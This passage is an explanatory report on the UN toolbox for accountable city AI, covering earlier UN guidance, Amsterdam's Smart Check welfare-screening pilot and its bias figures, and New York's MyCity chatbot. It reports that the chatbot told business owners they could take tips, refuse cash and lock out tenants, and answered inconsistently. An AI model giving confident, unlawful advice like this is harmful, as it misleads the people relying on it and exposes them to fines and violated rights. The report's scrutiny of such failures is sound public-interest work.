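# The UN toolbox for keeping people accountable when cities use AI

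## What was launched in Barcelona and who is behind it

The U4SSC Toolbox for People-Centred Smart Cities in the AI Era is United Nations guidance meant to keep people, not machines, accountable for the public decisions that cities make with artificial intelligence (AI). United for Smart Sustainable Cities (U4SSC), an initiative that three UN bodies coordinate, launched the toolbox in Barcelona on 4 November 2026. It is for mayors, city managers and policymakers who have to decide where AI could improve a public service, what safeguards it needs, and when not to use it.

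### The launch

The launch took place at the Smart City Expo World Congress, a yearly trade fair and conference where companies show technology to city officials. The 2026 congress, the fifteenth, ran from 3 to 5 November. People's Daily's *推进技术创新交流 赋能智慧城市建设* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 companies from 140 countries and regions attended. Much of what they brought was for sale. Xinhua's *Chinese companies showcase urban solutions at Barcelona's Smart City Expo* (2026) described a two-seat electric aircraft, humanoid robots for reception desks and traffic duty, and an automated kitchen that made French fries for visitors. The guidance counts turning down an AI system as a responsible choice, so a trade fair was a slightly odd place to publish it, though the officials who make such choices were there.

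The UN had its own pavilion at the congress for the first time. U4SSC credits the pavilion to two UN bodies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UN-Habitat, working with 17 others. U4SSC used it to celebrate its tenth anniversary, and had already held a four-hour special session at the congress on 5 November 2025. In early 2026 ITU signed a five-year agreement with the congress's organiser. The agreement makes U4SSC's annual special session part of the congress, according to Fira de Barcelona's *Smart City Expo and ITU join forces to shape global standards*.

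Sources give two launch dates. The Spanish version of the press release, ITU's *Una nueva guía de la ONU mantiene a las personas al mando* (2026), is dated 6 November and uses the word "hoy" (today). U4SSC's site and MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026) both give 4 November. The congress had already closed by the 6th, so the later date is probably when ITU sent out the news.

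### Where AI enters city services

*New UN guide keeps people in charge of AI in smart cities* (Gibson, 2026) contains the English text of the release. The release lists three uses of AI already common in city halls: chatbots that answer residents, algorithms that select roads for repair, and software that drives administrative decisions.

A resident might ask the chatbot on a city's website when the library opens, and the software replies without a clerk seeing the question or the answer. If the answer is wrong, the resident wastes a trip. The same chatbot could also answer questions about who qualifies for financial assistance, where a mistake could cost someone money they were entitled to.

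A city receives thousands of applications for welfare benefits but has staff to investigate only some of them. It uses software to compare each new application with past cases and flag those that resemble the ones where investigators found problems. A flag does not mean refusal, but flagged applicants face questions that others do not, and they may never learn that a program was the reason.

Road repair looks like the most technical of the three. Cameras or inspectors record the state of the streets, and software uses the records to give each street a damage score. The maintenance department gets a list with the most urgent repairs at the top and works down it until the money runs out.

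Suppose a city has money to repair one more street. The first candidate is a main road with a damage score of 5 out of 10 and 12,000 vehicles a day. The second is a residential street with a score of 9 and 600 vehicles a day. If the software ranks streets by damage alone, the residential street comes first. If it multiplies damage by traffic, the main road comes first, with 60,000 against 5,400. Neither formula is wrong, but the choice between them determines whether public money goes to the worst surface or the busiest one, which matters to people who live on quiet streets. A council would argue about that choice if it appeared in the budget. In the software it can look like a technical setting, and an engineer at the supplier may have chosen it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, which draws the same lesson from road repair, inspection data can help a city find damaged surfaces, but dividing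 a limited budget also involves public priorities, and officials have to be able to explain their choices.

Gaps in the data can also skew the list. A street that no inspection vehicle has visited has no score, however bad its potholes. In the text that Gibson carried, Anacláudia Rossbach, UN-Habitat's executive director, named data gaps among the things cities must address if AI is to serve informal settlements and other underserved areas.

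### Accountability, oversight and control

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, answer for it and put it right. For example, the resident whose street missed out can ask the city why. Someone is accountable for the decision if a particular official or department has to give her a better reason than "the computer ranked your street low", and has to correct the list if it is wrong. The software cannot fill that role because nobody can question it at a council meeting, discipline it or vote it out.

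Human oversight is a wider term that covers any arrangement in which a person reviews, supervises or can stop an AI system. MoveTheNeedle.news gives the examples of a planning officer who reads an AI-generated summary of an application before deciding on it, and a traffic controller who watches signals that adjust themselves and intervenes when necessary. The application waits for the officer's decision, but the signals keep changing unless the controller stops them, so a controller who looks away has in effect agreed to the changes.

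Meaningful human control is human oversight in which the person can change the outcome and does more than approve it. This standard is much harder to meet because an official needs enough understanding to question the system's output, enough time to consider it, and the authority to depart from it. An engineer who receives a ranked list of 400 streets on a Friday afternoon, with orders to sign it by five, is exercising human oversight in the broad sense but has no meaningful control. Her signature may even make matters worse for the resident, because the city can now point to a person who approved the list, although she had no real chance to judge it.

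A city can therefore involve a person in every AI-assisted decision and still let the software determine the outcomes. The case for or against the toolbox depends mostly on whether cities can prevent this.

### The organisations

ITU and UN-Habitat issued the toolbox together. ITU is the UN's specialised agency for telecommunications, though it now prefers to say digital technologies. It is based in Geneva and is older than the UN. The preamble to its *Letter of Intent* (2026) with the congress organiser gives its founding date as 17 May 1865. *Building a people-centred digital future* (Bueti, 2025) puts its membership at 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities, research institutes and international organisations. Much of ITU's work is writing technical standards, and one of its study groups writes them for smart cities.

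UN-Habitat, formally the UN Human Settlements Programme, works on housing and sustainable urban development. The third coordinator of U4SSC is the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), one of the UN's five regional commissions. UNECE's members include countries in North America and Central Asia as well as Europe.

Another 19 UN bodies support U4SSC, though this does not mean they wrote the toolbox. The list on U4SSC's home page includes some with an obvious interest in cities or technology, such as the UN Development Programme and UNESCO, and others with a less obvious connection, such as the UN staff pension fund.

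U4SSC has no authority over any city. In a 2024 brochure, it divided its work into expert groups and their publications, a set of performance indicators, and country hubs. More than 500 cities have adopted the indicators to measure their own progress, which gives U4SSC some reach. The publications come from thematic groups, which are committees of experts on a subject, and their leaders need not work for the UN. The city of Valencia leads the group on city platforms, according to Smart City València's *U4SSC City Platforms Working Group*. U4SSC's chair, Okan Geray, comes from Digital Dubai, a government body in the emirate. The whole initiative meets once a year to review the groups' work and go through a work plan, as it did at its ninth meeting (U4SSC, 2025). The tenth will take place online on 17 December 2026 and include an information session on the toolbox.

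Working Group 8 of the thematic group on digital transformation for people-centred cities produced the toolbox. The thematic group has nine working groups, and U4SSC's *Sustainable Digital Transformation* lists Edlam Yemeru of UN-Habitat, Cristina Bueti of ITU and Ramon Ferri of the consulting firm Deloitte among its co-leaders. The thematic group on city platforms and data spaces has a separate Working Group 8, which deals with land and housing data.

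Aline Matta and Bueti co-led the work on the toolbox. Matta, of UN-Habitat, heads UNITAC, the UN's technology accelerator for cities. Bueti is ITU's focal point on smart sustainable cities, and so has a leading role in both the working group and the thematic group above it. U4SSC's *Working Group 8 on Guiding Principles and Frameworks for People-Centred Smart Cities* gives the working group three tasks: to develop the toolbox as a reference for planners and policymakers, to make sure it reflects a common view across the UN system, and to review it regularly as technology changes and cities report what they have learned.

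ITU's *Digital Transformation and Cities Digest* (2025) invited policymakers, engineers, urban planners, researchers and anyone passionate about sustainable cities to join U4SSC's working groups by email. Working Group 8 met regularly online, with one meeting set for 23 September 2026, six weeks before the launch. ITU also held a global consultation on the draft, in a session described in its *Forum on AI and Citiverse* ("citiverse" is ITU's word for virtual worlds built around cities). This openness brings in practical knowledge that UN staff may lack. It also let industry take part in the drafting, alongside universities, cities and civil society, and some of the companies with most to contribute on city AI probably sell it.

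### The toolbox and its first release

The toolbox is a wider project that U4SSC intends to expand. U4SSC's *Publications* describes the 2026 report, *Guiding Principles and Frameworks for People-Centred Smart Cities in the AI Era*, as the toolbox's "first release". The report contains the principles, an eight-step cycle for putting them into practice, safeguards that depend on risk, measurement tools and templates. Further releases are to draw on the experience of pilot cities that try out the guidance in 2027. Any assessment of the 2026 report is therefore provisional, since Working Group 8 can still correct its faults.

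U4SSC also calls the toolbox the "UN People-Centred AI Toolbox" and the "U4SSC People-Centred Smart Cities Toolbox", which is confusing. In the same month it published eleven other guides and companion documents, on subjects from tourism data to cybersecurity, as well as assessments of two cities in the Dominican Republic. Two of the eleven deal with AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps without a person directing each one. ITU said the accompanying publications appeared alongside the toolbox, and they are not versions of it.

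All of this is non-binding guidance, which no court or regulator enforces. The UN produces a great deal of it. Tomorrow.City's *UN-Habitat. International Guidelines on People-Centred Smart Cities*, for instance, described an earlier UN-Habitat project as a "non-binding framework" on which governments could base their own regulations and plans. A city can make parts of such a document binding by copying them into its own rules or its contracts with suppliers.

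In the release, the UN calls the toolbox its "first system-wide toolbox" for keeping people accountable for public decisions in smart cities that use AI. "System-wide" refers to the UN system, the group of agencies, funds and programmes to which ITU and UN-Habitat belong. The word is important because U4SSC had already published a set of principles for AI in cities in February 2024.

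## 2016 to 2025: earlier UN guidance on AI in cities

U4SSC dates from 2016, eight years before it published those principles. Its most widely used product is a set of performance indicators for cities, which it based on an ITU standard called Y.4903. One indicator might be the share of homes with an internet connection. The indicators do not govern the software that cities use, so a high score would not help a resident find out who approved the software that flagged her benefit claim, or how to challenge it.

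*World Smart Cities Outlook 2024*, a report for UN-Habitat by Gerli, Mora and colleagues (2024), lists the indicators among several frameworks for assessing smart city projects. It found that cities had trouble applying such frameworks. Only 37% monitored the overall impact of their projects, and a municipal expert in Slovakia said "very few people" knew how to use the tools locally.

### The risk framework of 2022

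UN-Habitat addressed AI directly in 2022 in *AI & Cities*, a report by Koseki, Jameson and colleagues, produced with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The report was meant to help local authorities judge "where, and whether" AI would be appropriate, so not using AI was already an option four years before the toolbox. It sorted the risks by the five phases of a system's life: framing, design, implementation, deployment and maintenance. In *Global assessment of Responsible AI in cities*, Ben Dhaou, Isagah and colleagues (2024) later asked people who work on city AI how they saw these risks.

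Suppose a city wants software that ranks roads for repair. During framing, the city decides what the software is for. At this stage, respondents worried most about a shortage of skills (71%) and inadequate infrastructure (64%), and a city where nobody understands the software may well let the supplier define the problem. Design turns the purpose into something a computer can calculate, such as damage multiplied by traffic. Here the main worries were a mismatch with human values and a wider digital divide (58% each). During implementation, developers build the system, and more than half of respondents worried that its workings would be opaque and its results hard to explain.

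During deployment, when the software is used on real streets, the leading fear was weak security. Maintenance lasts as long as the city uses the system, and 62% saw a risk that feedback from users would not reach it. For example, if a resident reports that the list missed her street and nobody passes the report on, next year's list will probably miss the street too.

Koseki and colleagues included accountability among the principles they wanted a system to uphold throughout its life. In their view, whether a system is responsible depends on all the choices made in designing its life cycle, including those nobody spelled out. This is persuasive, but it makes it harder to find one person to answer for a decision. By the time the road list reaches an engineer's desk, people in several departments and at the supplier have all shaped it. The framework does include "uncertain accountability" as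 a risk, along with "mission creep", the gradual spread of a system to purposes beyond its original one. Each risk comes with questions for officials to reflect on, but they can do so without anyone becoming answerable for the result.

### The nine principles of 2024

Okan Geray, U4SSC's chair, led the work on its 2024 *Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities*. The leaders of the sub-groups came from organisations outside the UN, including the Tony Blair Institute, the research firm Gartner and the telecoms company Turkcell. They looked at about thirty earlier sets of AI principles, including those from UNESCO, Google and the research institute of the Chinese company Tencent, and drew up a common list. The document contains nine principles and is meant for cities of any size.

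| Principle | Aim | One suggested measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Obey all laws that apply, from local to international | Identify the relevant laws |
| Privacy preserving | Protect personal data | Anonymise data or obtain consent |
| Fair and inclusive | Avoid bias and leave no group out | Use diverse data |
| Explainable and transparent | Understand how a system reaches its results | Publish an AI register, a public list of the city's systems |
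| Accountable | Let people question and correct results | Set up appeals |
| Safe and secure | Prevent harm and resist attacks | Prepare a fallback in case the system fails |
| High performing and robust | Keep results good enough in real conditions | Test with realistic data |
| Assessed for impact and sustainability | Foresee effects on society, the economy and the environment | Carry out an impact assessment |
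| Enabling human autonomy | Keep people in charge of the system | Keep the ability to switch it off |

U4SSC treated only the first principle as compulsory, because the law applies anyway. Cities choose among the other eight, so a city could follow the framework fully and still leave out accountability. U4SSC allowed this flexibility because cities differ in their laws, economies and forms of government. These differences are a fair reason to let cities choose their methods, but it is much less clear why they would make it unnecessary for someone to answer for a decision.

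In a few lines on accountability, U4SSC argued that cities should preserve people's ability to question a wrong result and have it corrected, as they usually can when no AI is involved. It suggested appeals, independent audits, checks on whether a result can be reproduced, and "human accountability" for both the design of a system and its results, but did not specify which person should be accountable.

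The chapter on governance divides the work into setting the principles, carrying them out and checking compliance. A city can give each job to a single agency, leave it to every agency separately, or mix the two. An appendix has a form for listing the agencies responsible for each principle. A resident could learn from a completed form which agency is responsible for fairness in general, but not who is accountable for the decision on her own application. U4SSC warned that leaving compliance to every agency separately could make the checks inconsistent across the city. It did not mention the more obvious problem that agencies would be checking their own work.

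Of the nine principles, human autonomy is closest to the toolbox's main idea. U4SSC wanted people to determine how a system works, what its limits are, and when and how to intervene while it runs. A city can require a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the process, and can set in advance the points or conditions at which that person steps in. People also decide whether testing has given them enough confidence to use the system.

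However, the city may choose how independent a system should be, and U4SSC gives "fully autonomous" as one example. People can therefore have what U4SSC calls "complete human autonomy" over a system that acts alone, as long as they decided beforehand that it should. This may be good enough for traffic signals. For benefit claims, the last human decision would come months before the claim, from someone who knew nothing about the claimant.

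The more serious gap is that the principle does not require the person who steps in to have the time, knowledge or authority to overrule the software. The engineer with 400 streets to approve by five o'clock on a Friday would satisfy it, because it calls for human oversight but not for meaningful human control.

U4SSC was more specific about impact assessments, the structured studies of whom a system could harm and how. It recommended that a city define the area and period each study covers and look at social effects (including health and cultural heritage), economic effects (including jobs and wages) and environmental effects together. Because such studies take money and effort, U4SSC said cities could limit them to systems with a potentially high impact. This option is sensible for a small city that cannot study every chatbot. But a city has to know something about a system's effects before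 it can class them as minor, and U4SSC gave no threshold or quick test for doing so. An official might exempt road-repair software because it handles no personal data, although it helps determine which neighbourhoods get public money.

The method for putting all this into practice has four steps:

1. The city records which principles, rules and supporting programmes it already has.
2. It chooses its principles, assigns agencies to them and decides whether to issue them as a law, regulation, policy or guideline.
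3. It puts the principles to work with the help of what U4SSC calls enablers, such as staff training, research grants and tax breaks.
4. It compares the results with what it intended and corrects whatever fell short.

The second step matters most for accountability, because agencies are free to ignore a guideline, whereas breaking a law or regulation can bring penalties. U4SSC suggested that a city could start with a guideline and turn it into something stricter as it gained experience. But the steps are for introducing principles, not particular AI systems, so a city could complete all four without asking who is responsible for a chatbot it has already bought.

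### How many cities had rules

The *Global assessment* gave UN-Habitat some evidence of how far cities had got with AI. To produce it, researchers at a United Nations University unit that studies digital government sent out a survey in English, French, Portuguese and Spanish, searched documents for examples of city AI, compiled 70 case studies and discussed the findings with more than 100 experts and officials.

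The survey is weak evidence about the world's cities. Ben Dhaou and colleagues report approximately 118 responses from 122 municipalities, which is puzzling unless some people answered for more than one. They distributed the questions through networks of city managers, researchers and others, so the results describe whoever chose to reply. The regional percentages are especially unreliable; those for Africa, for example, come from only four countries (Ethiopia, Gambia, Nigeria and South Africa).

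Still, the results suggest that few cities had governance designed for AI. Of the cities that were already piloting or using AI, 15% had a clear framework for governing it. Among those with AI in full use, 72% relied on the bodies that managed their other computer systems. Ben Dhaou and colleagues doubted that this was enough, since AI brings risks that ordinary software does not. Only 38% of the cities with AI in use tracked how well it performed. Of the 70 case studies, just three had governance measures of their own, and most of the rest depended on national strategies. Cities often worked with outside partners without defining what each partner was responsible for, which can leave nobody accountable.

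One of the cases is Trelleborg, a Swedish municipality where software processes applications for home care, sickness benefits and unemployment benefits. In their summary, Ben Dhaou and colleagues blame the municipality's lack of adequate governance for risks of unfair treatment. Their account of the case is milder, reporting that social workers feared for their jobs and outside observers feared the software might exclude vulnerable people. These fears are good reasons to check what the software does, but the account describes no applicant who wrongly lost a benefit.

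In its *Draft international guidelines on people-centred smart cities* (2025), UN-Habitat also argued that cities needed guidance because "only 36% of cities globally" had adopted ethical guidelines for AI and 20% had data protection regulations. An earlier draft dated 10 February (UN-Habitat, 2025) contains the same sentence.

The first number matches one in the *Outlook*, where Gerli and colleagues report that 36% of municipalities declared they had citywide ethical guidelines for AI. It probably comes from their main survey, which UN-Habitat, the development bank CAF and Edinburgh Napier University launched in 2022. The 177 cities with a smart city vision made up 61% of that sample, which implies about 290 cities. If the 36% does come from this survey, it represents roughly 105 cities describing themselves, in a sample that Gerli and colleagues acknowledge was thin in Central Asia and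 in West and Central Africa. The phrase "of cities globally" is too strong for such limited evidence. The answers are also old, given that ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022.

Gerli and colleagues offered the 36% as a sign that local governments were taking the lead while national and international guidance lagged behind. The guidelines added "only" and presented the same number as a sign of neglect. Either reading is possible, but a municipality that has guidelines may not apply them. Only 16% of municipalities found it easy to enforce ethical guidelines for technology.

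The 20% figure is harder to trace and seems to conflict with other evidence. Ben Dhaou and colleagues found that most of the cities they surveyed had a policy framework that included personal data protection, and Gerli and colleagues counted data protection laws in 70% of countries. The most likely explanation is that the 20% covers only rules that cities made for themselves, since Ben Dhaou and colleagues' survey offered separate answers for city and national rules. If so, a national law still protected many people in the other 80% of cities, as one does in every city in the European Union.

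### The International Guidelines

The draft that contained these figures came from resolution 2/1, which the UN Habitat Assembly, where UN member states oversee UN-Habitat's work, adopted in June 2023. The member states asked UN-Habitat to start developing international guidelines on people-centred smart cities, as a non-binding framework for national and local rules, and to bring them back for possible approval.

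UN-Habitat appointed 31 experts nominated by governments. They met monthly and held three longer meetings, the first in Strasbourg in April 2024 and the last online in January 2025. UN-Habitat also ran five regional consultations in November 2024 and opened the third draft to public comment. In that draft, UN-Habitat (2024) argued that technologies are not neutral and that, without proper regulation, their use may infringe fundamental rights. Minutes of the second long meeting (UN-Habitat, 2024) record a call for a way to track whether anyone carried out the guidelines, and a reply that this would come later. The March 2025 text includes a section on monitoring and evaluation.

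The guidelines cover digital technology in general, of which AI is only one part. Their four themes are shared prosperity, sustainability and resilience, community participation, and human rights and inclusion. Four further parts deal with what cities need to pursue them, such as skills and money. UN-Habitat separated its recommendations for national governments from those for local and regional governments, which helps show who should do what.

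It also wrote that "all stakeholders share the responsibility of implementing the principles", a group that includes companies, universities, civil society and governments. Such wording is probably unavoidable in a text that so many parties helped to draft, but it is of little use to a resident with a complaint, because each party can say that another is responsible.

UN-Habitat submitted the March document for the Assembly's session in Nairobi on 29 and 30 May 2025, under the agenda item for adopting the session's outcomes. The document shows what UN-Habitat proposed, but not what governments accepted. Approval would not have made the guidelines binding, because the draft recommends that states apply them "on a voluntary basis".

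The UN Development Programme (UNDP) worked with the Institute for Human Rights and Business, which is outside the UN, on a toolkit released in July 2025.

### Was the toolbox the first?

The toolbox, which the UN calls the "first system-wide toolbox", is hardly the first UN guidance on its subject. In 2022, Koseki and colleagues covered risks across an AI system's life and the choice of whether to use AI at all. By February 2024, U4SSC had recommended appeals, audits, public registers, impact assessments, planned points for human intervention and an off switch. A city that followed all of this advice would have had much of what it needed to hold officials accountable, but no clear rule on which official was responsible.

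If "system-wide" means that many parts of the UN took part, the term describes the 2024 principles just as well. Nineteen UN bodies hold the copyright in them, including the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. ITU and UN-Habitat had already been co-chairing a UN workstream on AI for people-centred smart cities with UNESCO and UNDP since 2022.

But the 2024 principles carry a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent those of their organisations or U4SSC's members. The nineteen UN bodies that owned the text therefore did not have to stand by it, even though it recommends accountability.

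ITU and UN-Habitat issued the toolbox jointly, so a city can now take questions about the guidance to either agency. ITU also reaches engineers and suppliers, while UN-Habitat reaches city governments. Until 2026, a conscientious city manager had to reconcile U4SSC's nine principles and four steps with UN-Habitat's five phases of risk and eight-part guidelines. A common text could greatly reduce the work for a small city.

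The claim holds best in a narrow form, which is that no earlier text had both the backing of these two agencies and a full set of working tools, such as the templates in the 2026 report. The 2024 principles came with two blank tables. Better tools will help cities that have someone to use them, but only 30% of respondents to Ben Dhaou and colleagues' survey said their city had an adequate budget for building AI skills.

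## 2023 to 2026: city AI systems that failed in Amsterdam and New York

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, software to screen welfare applications and pick out those worth investigating. The city had both money and skilled staff, but a trial was disappointing, and the city stopped the project about three months later. In autumn 2023, New York put a chatbot online to tell business owners what the law required of them. Reporters showed that it was advising people to break the law, but the city left it online for another 22 months.

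### What Smart Check predicted

Dutch officials had reason to be careful because the national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. Amsterdam had also once scored welfare applicants on characteristics including gender, neighbourhood and parenthood. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later investigated whether the city had done better with Smart Check. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) contains their joint account.

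In Amsterdam a caseworker looks at every welfare application and passes the suspicious ones to investigators. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced, and the applicant may have to wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said this could mean the city had "wrongly harassed people".

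Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's initial review of an application. It predicted whether the application was "investigation-worthy", meaning it probably contained a serious error, fraudulent or not. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of investigations. It forecast savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

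The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to identify which of 15 data points tended to go with a problem. These included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose a type of model that lets staff see which data points raised a score. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

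Staff had decided which past cases in the training data were "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation, so the model could learn the staff's prejudices along with their expertise. The data also came mostly from people who had already looked suspicious to someone. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The training data therefore included few of the ordinary applications that the model would mostly assess.

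### Safeguards and objections before the pilot

Before trying the software on real applicants, Amsterdam did much of what U4SSC later recommended in its 2024 principles. The city assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, tested for bias and entered the system in a public register. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

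The people whom Smart Check would screen opposed it. In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, told the city to stop developing the system. It argued that running everyone's personal data through an algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped age and some other variables in response, but carried on. The city's account of the project on openresearch.amsterdam credits the council with a "crucial role" in the development, although the city did not follow the council's main advice, which was not to develop the system at all.

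Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that officials could correct a bias against migrants as a whole and still leave one against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postal codes. A city can divide its residents into groups in endless ways, so it can never test every group for bias.

Elected councillors learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt officials were informing the council rather than asking for its vote.

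### How the city measured bias

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were justified. People with a non-Western nationality fared worst, as the model wrongly flagged them almost twice as often as people with a Western nationality.

Lighthouse's percentages for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show how the calculation works. Applied to 1,000 people in each group, they give these results:

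| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Measured against all applicants, the model treated non-Dutch people worse, because it wrongly flagged about 30% more of them (177 compared with 137). But it treated Dutch people worse when measured by the share of flags that were mistakes, which was 40% for Dutch applicants (137 of 346) and 33% for non-Dutch applicants (177 of 530).

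Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. The city reasoned that an unjustified investigation harms the person investigated, and it wanted to spread this burden evenly. That seems a reasonable choice for a welfare office. But as Lighthouse explains, if two groups actually differ in how often they make mistakes, narrowing the gap on one measure of fairness will widen it on another.

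The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among justified investigations, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among unjustified investigations, it did the opposite.

An example shows how this can move errors from one group to another. Its figures are invented, except for the threshold of 0.56. Suppose the old files contain 100 investigations of people with several recent addresses, 80 of them non-Western and 20 Western. Of these, 48 of the non-Western people and 12 of the Western people had made a serious error. The files also contain 100 investigations of people with missing bank statements, 20 of them non-Western and 80 Western. Of these, 10 of the non-Western people and 40 of the Western people had made a serious error.

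A very simple model could use the share of past errors as its score. People with several addresses would score 0.60, and people with missing statements would score 0.50. With a threshold of 0.56, the model would flag only people with several addresses.

Now the city counts each justified investigation of a non-Western person as half a case and each one of a Western person as one and a half. For unjustified investigations it swaps the weights. The scores change as follows:

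- For several addresses, the justified cases come to 48 × 0.5 + 12 × 1.5 = 42. The unjustified ones come to 32 × 1.5 + 8 × 0.5 = 52. The score falls to 42 ÷ 94, or 0.45.
- For missing statements, the justified cases come to 40 × 1.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 65. The unjustified ones come to 40 × 0.5 + 10 × 1.5 = 35. The score rises to 65 ÷ 100, or 0.65.

The model now flags people with missing statements and ignores those with several addresses.

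Next, 100 people from each group apply. Among the non-Western applicants, 30 have several addresses and 10 others have missing statements. Among the Western applicants, 10 have several addresses and 30 others have missing statements. Half of the people with each pattern have done nothing wrong. Before the reweighting, the model wrongly flags 15 non-Western applicants and 5 Western ones. Afterwards, it wrongly flags 5 non-Western applicants and 15 Western ones, even though it never uses nationality to score anybody.

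A real city would choose less extreme weights and adjust them until the results were similar across groups. Amsterdam did this with the older applications, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the balance depends on how common each pattern is in each group, which may differ in the next set of applicants. Lighthouse also found that the correction had widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

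### The pilot of 2023

Lighthouse dates the pilot to June through August 2023, but the city dates its start to April. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

In the pilot, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The 22% is relative, so if the model had wrongly flagged 100 of every 1,000 men (an invented figure), it would have wrongly flagged 122 of every 1,000 women. The pilot was meant to improve on the city's caseworkers, who had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

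Lighthouse could partly explain why the model flagged too many people. More than half the cases in the model's training data had merited investigation, so the threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it. Lighthouse found it harder to explain why the bias had reversed.

Accounts also differ on how well the software worked. Lighthouse found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance of finding a problem hardly changed. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation concluded that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

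Lighthouse's version is more convincing because Lighthouse published its method and worked from totals supplied by the city. Even so, nobody had a clean comparison between the model and the caseworkers. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but according to the joint account, a person reviewed the same applications. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness* (a machine-translated title), may reconcile the two. It says an employee checks the label after the software has assigned it, so the check is not an independent second opinion.

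That employee was the first of three people to handle a flagged case. A second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. The city called this "meaningful human intervention". It also wrote work instructions and trained staff to guard against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite reasons to doubt it.

These steps could have corrected a wrong flag on an individual applicant, but they could not have revealed the bias, however attentive the staff were. An employee reviewing one woman's application cannot see that the model wrongly flags women more often than men. Someone has to add up the results for hundreds of people to see that, which Amsterdam did and many cities would not have done.

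### Who answered for Smart Check

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. At a later meeting he said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The council agreed with his decision the following April.

This is fairly full accountability, since an identifiable politician explained a decision in public to a body that could challenge him. But it came late. Councillors had little chance to question him before the pilot, and stopping it did not help the people whom the software had already sent to investigators without good reason.

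The register was less useful to residents than it should have been. The only contact in the entry is a general email address. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, when it listed the system as out of use, but it left in claims that the model treats most groups more equally than the old process did and chooses cases better than staff. Those claims reflect the city's hopes before the pilot, and the entry doesn't include the pilot's results.

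The city estimated that it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The first figure is rough because existing teams did much of the work. Councillors never learned the exact cost. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to deal with people in person.

Some people questioned the decision to stop the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials.

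The case for giving Smart Check more time was weak. If it found problems no more reliably than caseworkers, the city had little to gain from further trials on people applying for welfare. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, notes that one can really establish discrimination only after it has occurred, so another year of testing could also have harmed applicants. The critics are right about caseworker bias, though. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed it several times.

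### What the MyCity chatbot told business owners

New York's chatbot made no decisions about people, so it might have seemed less risky than Smart Check. It was part of MyCity, a portal for city services, and ran on Microsoft's AI service. The city promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", including advice on how to avoid violations and fines.

The news outlet The Markup tested it by asking questions a business owner might have and comparing the answers with the law. The outlet published the results with two local newsrooms on 29 March 2024. The investigation is also available as a later repost, The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026). Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC, a legal aid organisation, ran her own test and found the error about lockouts.

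| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law of 2020 |
| Do landlords have to accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or family lives |
| Can a landlord lock a tenant out? | Yes | No, once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
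| Are there rules on telling staff about schedule changes? | No | Yes |

The chatbot did not always give the same answer to the same question. A reporter once got the correct answer, that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten of The Markup's staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. An official who tried the question once before the launch could easily have gotten the correct answer and concluded that the chatbot was reliable.

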